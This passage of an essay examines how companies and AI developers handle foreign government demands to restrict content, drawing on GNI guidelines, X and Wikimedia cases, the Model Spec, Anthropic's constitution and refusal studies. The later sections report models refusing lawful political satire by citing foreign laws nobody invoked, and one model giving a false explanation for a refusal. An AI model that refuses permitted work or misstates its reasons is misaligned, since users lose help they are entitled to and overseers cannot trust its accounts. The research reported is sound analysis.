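7. Publish: The company discloses the laws that make it restrict content and its policy for responding to governments.

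The guidelines give the fourth step as an example for demands about personal information. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Domestic Cases Asserting Global Internet Jurisdiction* applies that step to legal orders in general, and warns that overlapping claims of worldwide jurisdiction would make it harder for companies to comply with governments without incurring liability.

Suppose the distant state in the cartoon case writes to the American company and demands that its agent stop helping with religious satire anywhere. Even if the company accepted the letter as official, it would read the state's jurisdiction narrowly and apply the ban, at most, to users in that state, so the Canadian would still get his cartoon. If the state passed its law but never wrote to the company, the company would have no demand to consider.

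The guidelines build on the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws wherever they operate and, when legal requirements conflict with human rights, "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" (quoted in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Under the official commentary, companies should honor these principles as far as circumstances allow and be able to show that they tried.

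Principle 23 uses the word "applicable" without defining it, as do the instructions developers give to agents. The phrase "wherever they operate" suggests that a company needs some link to the country, and it has none to the distant state. The principle is less helpful to the teacher in that state who wants to draw the same cartoon, because "seek ways" can mean anything from filing a lawsuit to sending a polite letter.

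### Who checks the companies

Independent assessors review each member every two years. The initiative's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to implement the principles, with improvement over time. A company can meet this forgiving standard while obeying most demands, as long as it has a procedure and is getting better at following it. In the first two rounds, which ended in 2014 and 2016, the board found that every company it assessed had met the standard.

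Assessors also depend on what companies can show them. Lawyers may withhold privileged documents, and secrecy laws may prevent a company from admitting that it received a demand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, left the initiative for this reason in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. The initiative's fifth round of assessments, which began in 2024, staggers the reviews and lets a broader group of members take part, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases 2024 Annual Report*.

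Some AI developers are covered through older businesses, since Google, Microsoft and Meta are long-standing members of the Global Network Initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members as of 2025. The initiative's *News & Media Releases* announces its newest company member, AppLogic Networks, which joined in November 2026. In 2024 the US restricted exports to the company, which was called Sandvine until 2025, for several months because the Egyptian government had used its technology to censor and monitor the web. Membership thus commits a company to future assessment without certifying that its record is clean.

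### X, Wikimedia and the trouble with compliance rates

Elon Musk said in April 2022 that by free speech he simply meant whatever matches the law. He bought Twitter that October and later renamed it X. His definition, adopted as company policy, is close to premise 1 of the critic's argument. In 2023 the news site Rest of World examined the company's own filings with Lumen, the public database of legal demands. In Musk's first six months as owner, Twitter received 971 demands from governments and courts and complied fully with 808, or 83 percent, up from about 50 percent in the year before.

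X reported complying with about 70 percent of the more than 70,000 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2024. But in 2025 it went to court in India to challenge the country's system for ordering removals, and lost.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is at the other extreme. Its first transparency report says that in the two years to June 2014 it received 304 requests from governments and private parties to change or remove content, and granted none. In April 2017 Turkey blocked Wikipedia over articles that linked the Turkish state to jihadist groups in Syria. The foundation refused to comply, and in December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated free expression. Turkey restored access the next month, almost three years after the block began.

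Even the Wikimedia Foundation has complied with an order it was contesting. In October 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered it to take down a Wikipedia article about a defamation suit that an Indian news agency had brought against the foundation. Wikimedia appealed, but hid the page from readers worldwide for about six months. India's Supreme Court overturned the order in May 2025.

A national block would reduce X's revenue, because X sells advertising and subscriptions in the countries that send it demands. Wikimedia would lose readers but little money, since it is funded mostly by donations.

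Compliance rates are a poor measure of how companies decide which government demands to honor. A single request can name one post or thousands, and the mix of subjects differs by country. Japan sent Twitter more removal demands than any other country in 2021, and most of them concerned drugs, obscenity or moneylending, while Turkish demands were far more often political. Meta's count of the items it restricts under local law doesn't show how many requests it refused. A government request may also lead a company to remove a post for breaking the company's own rules. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through an independent trust to review its content decisions, has asked Meta to count such requests separately from those based on national law.

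Suppose one government sends a company 100 demands, 90 about fraud and 10 about critics, and the company obeys only the ones about fraud. Another government sends 10 demands, all about critics, and the company obeys five. The company's compliance rate is 90 percent for the first government and 50 percent for the second, but only the second government silenced any critics.

### What AI developers have written down

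AI developers mostly address the question in documents that describe how their models should behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude.

Under the Model Spec's first version, models were not to "promote, facilitate or engage" in illegal activity. Thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 revision instead required them not to actively break the law themselves. Under the first version, a model might refuse to tell the Canadian how to set up a website for satire, because that could "facilitate" a crime. Under the much narrower revision, it could help with everything except posting the cartoon.

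The 2025 versions put the rule under the heading "Comply with applicable laws". Under this rule, an agent should refuse any part of its task that would be illegal. These versions gave no test for which country's law applies, so they left premise 2 open.

The Model Spec has OpenAI's models follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to the developers who build products on the models, and then to users. Foreign governments aren't part of that chain, so an agent that finds a government's order on a web page should treat it like any other text from a third party. A foreign statute can still affect the agent, but only through OpenAI's rule about applicable laws.

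OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists keeping the company's "license to operate" among its three goals, and says that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. OpenAI needs governments' permission to do business, but the separation is sensible because a model that weighed OpenAI's access to each market would start to resemble the AI henchman.

OpenAI also adapts its models for particular countries. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, governments repeatedly say they want AI they can build with the company, not just a translated product. Its pilot in Estonia gives students a version of ChatGPT that uses the local curriculum. That use is unlikely to draw objections, but the same method could suit a government that wants its history told differently. By late 2025, the Model Spec said that localization may not override its more important principles, except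 to comply with the law. This exception applies where a government has the most leverage, because a government that wants something changed can usually pass a law.

Anthropic's constitution, in the version published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. The values it lists for Claude to weigh include the rule of law and legitimate authority, as well as political and religious freedom. In the cartoon case these values conflict, unless Claude first decides that the distant state has no authority over a Canadian. To help decide whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process was fair, whether the power is accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and whether it is exercised openly. These questions resemble the process test for foreign laws, and a well-run democracy that banned satire worldwide would pass most of them. Anthropic wrote them mainly to stop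 Claude from helping people seize power, so it would be unfair to expect them to settle which foreign laws Claude should honor.

Both documents give more careful guidance than an instruction to obey the law. But neither has an equivalent of the third and fourth steps in the companies' procedure, under which an agent would interpret a foreign state's jurisdiction narrowly and obey that state only within its territory.

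### How models treat restrictive laws in practice

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven kinds of request about political leaders and institutions to ten models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent them in English from Australia, where they are all legal.

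| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give an opinion on a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or write violent satire | 94% | 92% |

Some models gave legal reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce a flyer that criticizes Thailand's king "or violates lèse-majesté laws". DeepSeek-V3 warned that a flyer about the Saudi government might break Saudi law. No government had to ask for these refusals, which look much like the result that critics of law-deferring agents fear.

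However, law explains only part of the pattern. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers the board requested against President Erdoğan, although Turkey regularly prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. Models might behave this way because they learned which subjects people find sensitive or because they were trained to protect users' safety, but the board could not determine the cause. Some of the board's figures for individual models differ between the text and a table, so the averages are more reliable than any ranking of the models.

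*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's response depends on who made a rule. The study used 1,290 requests for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were fair, and the others were unjust, absurd, badly applied, open to an obvious exception or imposed by someone without the authority to make them. Across 18 configurations, models withheld useful help in 75.4 percent of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience. They helped somewhat more often, 32.9 percent of the time, when the rule-maker lacked authority, a category that includes bodies acting outside their jurisdiction.

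In 57.5 percent of cases with a defective rule, the models discussed whether it deserved to be followed, but many then declined to help anyway. Grok-4 helped people evade defective rules most often, at 58 percent. It also helped them evade a third of the fair rules, so it was less strict overall but not much better at telling the two apart.

These numbers probably overstate how often an agent would refuse the Canadian. The users in the study asked for help evading a rule that someone was applying to them, whereas the Canadian has no rule to evade unless his agent brings one up. More than half of the study's cases with defective rules also required information that could be dangerous in itself.

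Neither study isolated the most important question here, which is what a model does when told that a foreign law forbids a request that is legal where the user lives. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) already compares how agents act with and without excerpts from EU law in their instructions. A researcher could easily replace those excerpts with the distant state's ban and tell the agent that its user is in Toronto.

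### Can the procedure work for agents?

The companies' procedure relies on people reading demands. X's 70,000 requests in six months came to almost 400 a day, which is hard but possible for a legal department to handle. An agent that checked every action against every country's statutes could generate that many questions in a few minutes, and none would come with an official letter to examine or a named official to ask what the law means.

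A developer could keep human review by having its agents automatically follow only the law of the user's country and laws against direct harm to people elsewhere, such as fraud. The agents would ignore any other foreign law until the state that passed it sent the developer a specific demand. Staff would review the demand once and, if they honored it, apply it only in that state. The Canadian could publish his cartoon without the agent considering the ban. Governments could respond by using AI to send demands in bulk, but the developer could answer identical demands with a single decision.

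User notice is harder for AI developers to copy. When the Oversight Board's testers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a protest flyer about Erdoğan, it told them it couldn't make one about any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it wrote all five flyers against President Trump. The board warns that models' explanations are unreliable, so an agent's account of a refusal can't replace a notice from a legal department. The developer would need to record which law or policy caused the refusal and show the user that record. It would also have to tell the companies that build products on its model about the restriction, since they may pass it on without knowing it exists.

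Shi Tao's case would also be worse with an agent. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla 2026) describes how agents can access a user's email, work messages, browsing history and passwords. Investigators can also trace a prompt to the person who typed it, as American authorities did in a child-abuse investigation. The distant state might therefore ask the developer for the names of everyone who requested a satirical cartoon. Deleting the records promptly would protect those users better than a good procedure for refusing demands.

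Money and fear influence human reviewers too. The guidelines tell companies to protect the "safety and liberty" of their staff, which is right, but it means that a government that can threaten local employees gets more of its demands met than one that can't. Musk told the BBC in 2023 that Twitter would obey India's laws if the alternative was its employees going to prison. The guidelines also let companies choose which demands to fight, based partly on cost and the chance of winning, so a user in a small market with weak courts can expect less help than one in Germany.

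Liability adds to the pressure. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* warns that making intermediaries liable for AI-generated content may lead them to remove too much material. A developer that could be fined for its agent's mistakes, but not for its needless refusals, would have a reason to prefer refusals.

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they can bargain and delay. A company can ask an official to narrow a demand, offer to block one page in one country, or wait for an election. Officials sometimes drop a request when asked to sign it. Wikimedia delayed long enough for a Turkish court to rule in its favor. An agent that complies at once loses these opportunities, and the government never learns that anyone objected.

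The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* concedes that bargaining has limits. Even principled companies acting together may not change what happens in difficult countries, and each company decides for itself whether to enter or leave.

Critics reply that the people doing the bargaining are unelected. A few lawyers in California may decide whether Thais can read about their king, or whether an Indian court order takes effect in Canada. The Global Network Initiative gives outsiders some influence through its assessments, but its activist, academic and investor members weren't elected either.

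This criticism, like the worry about agents choosing their own laws, is weaker when a company only declines to apply a foreign ban in Canada. Decisions to comply are more worrying, because a company can apply a government's request worldwide without telling anyone. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish their policies on government demands and disclose how they respond to requests that affect a model's output, including requests made during training. A government could require that disclosure without telling companies which foreign demands to accept.
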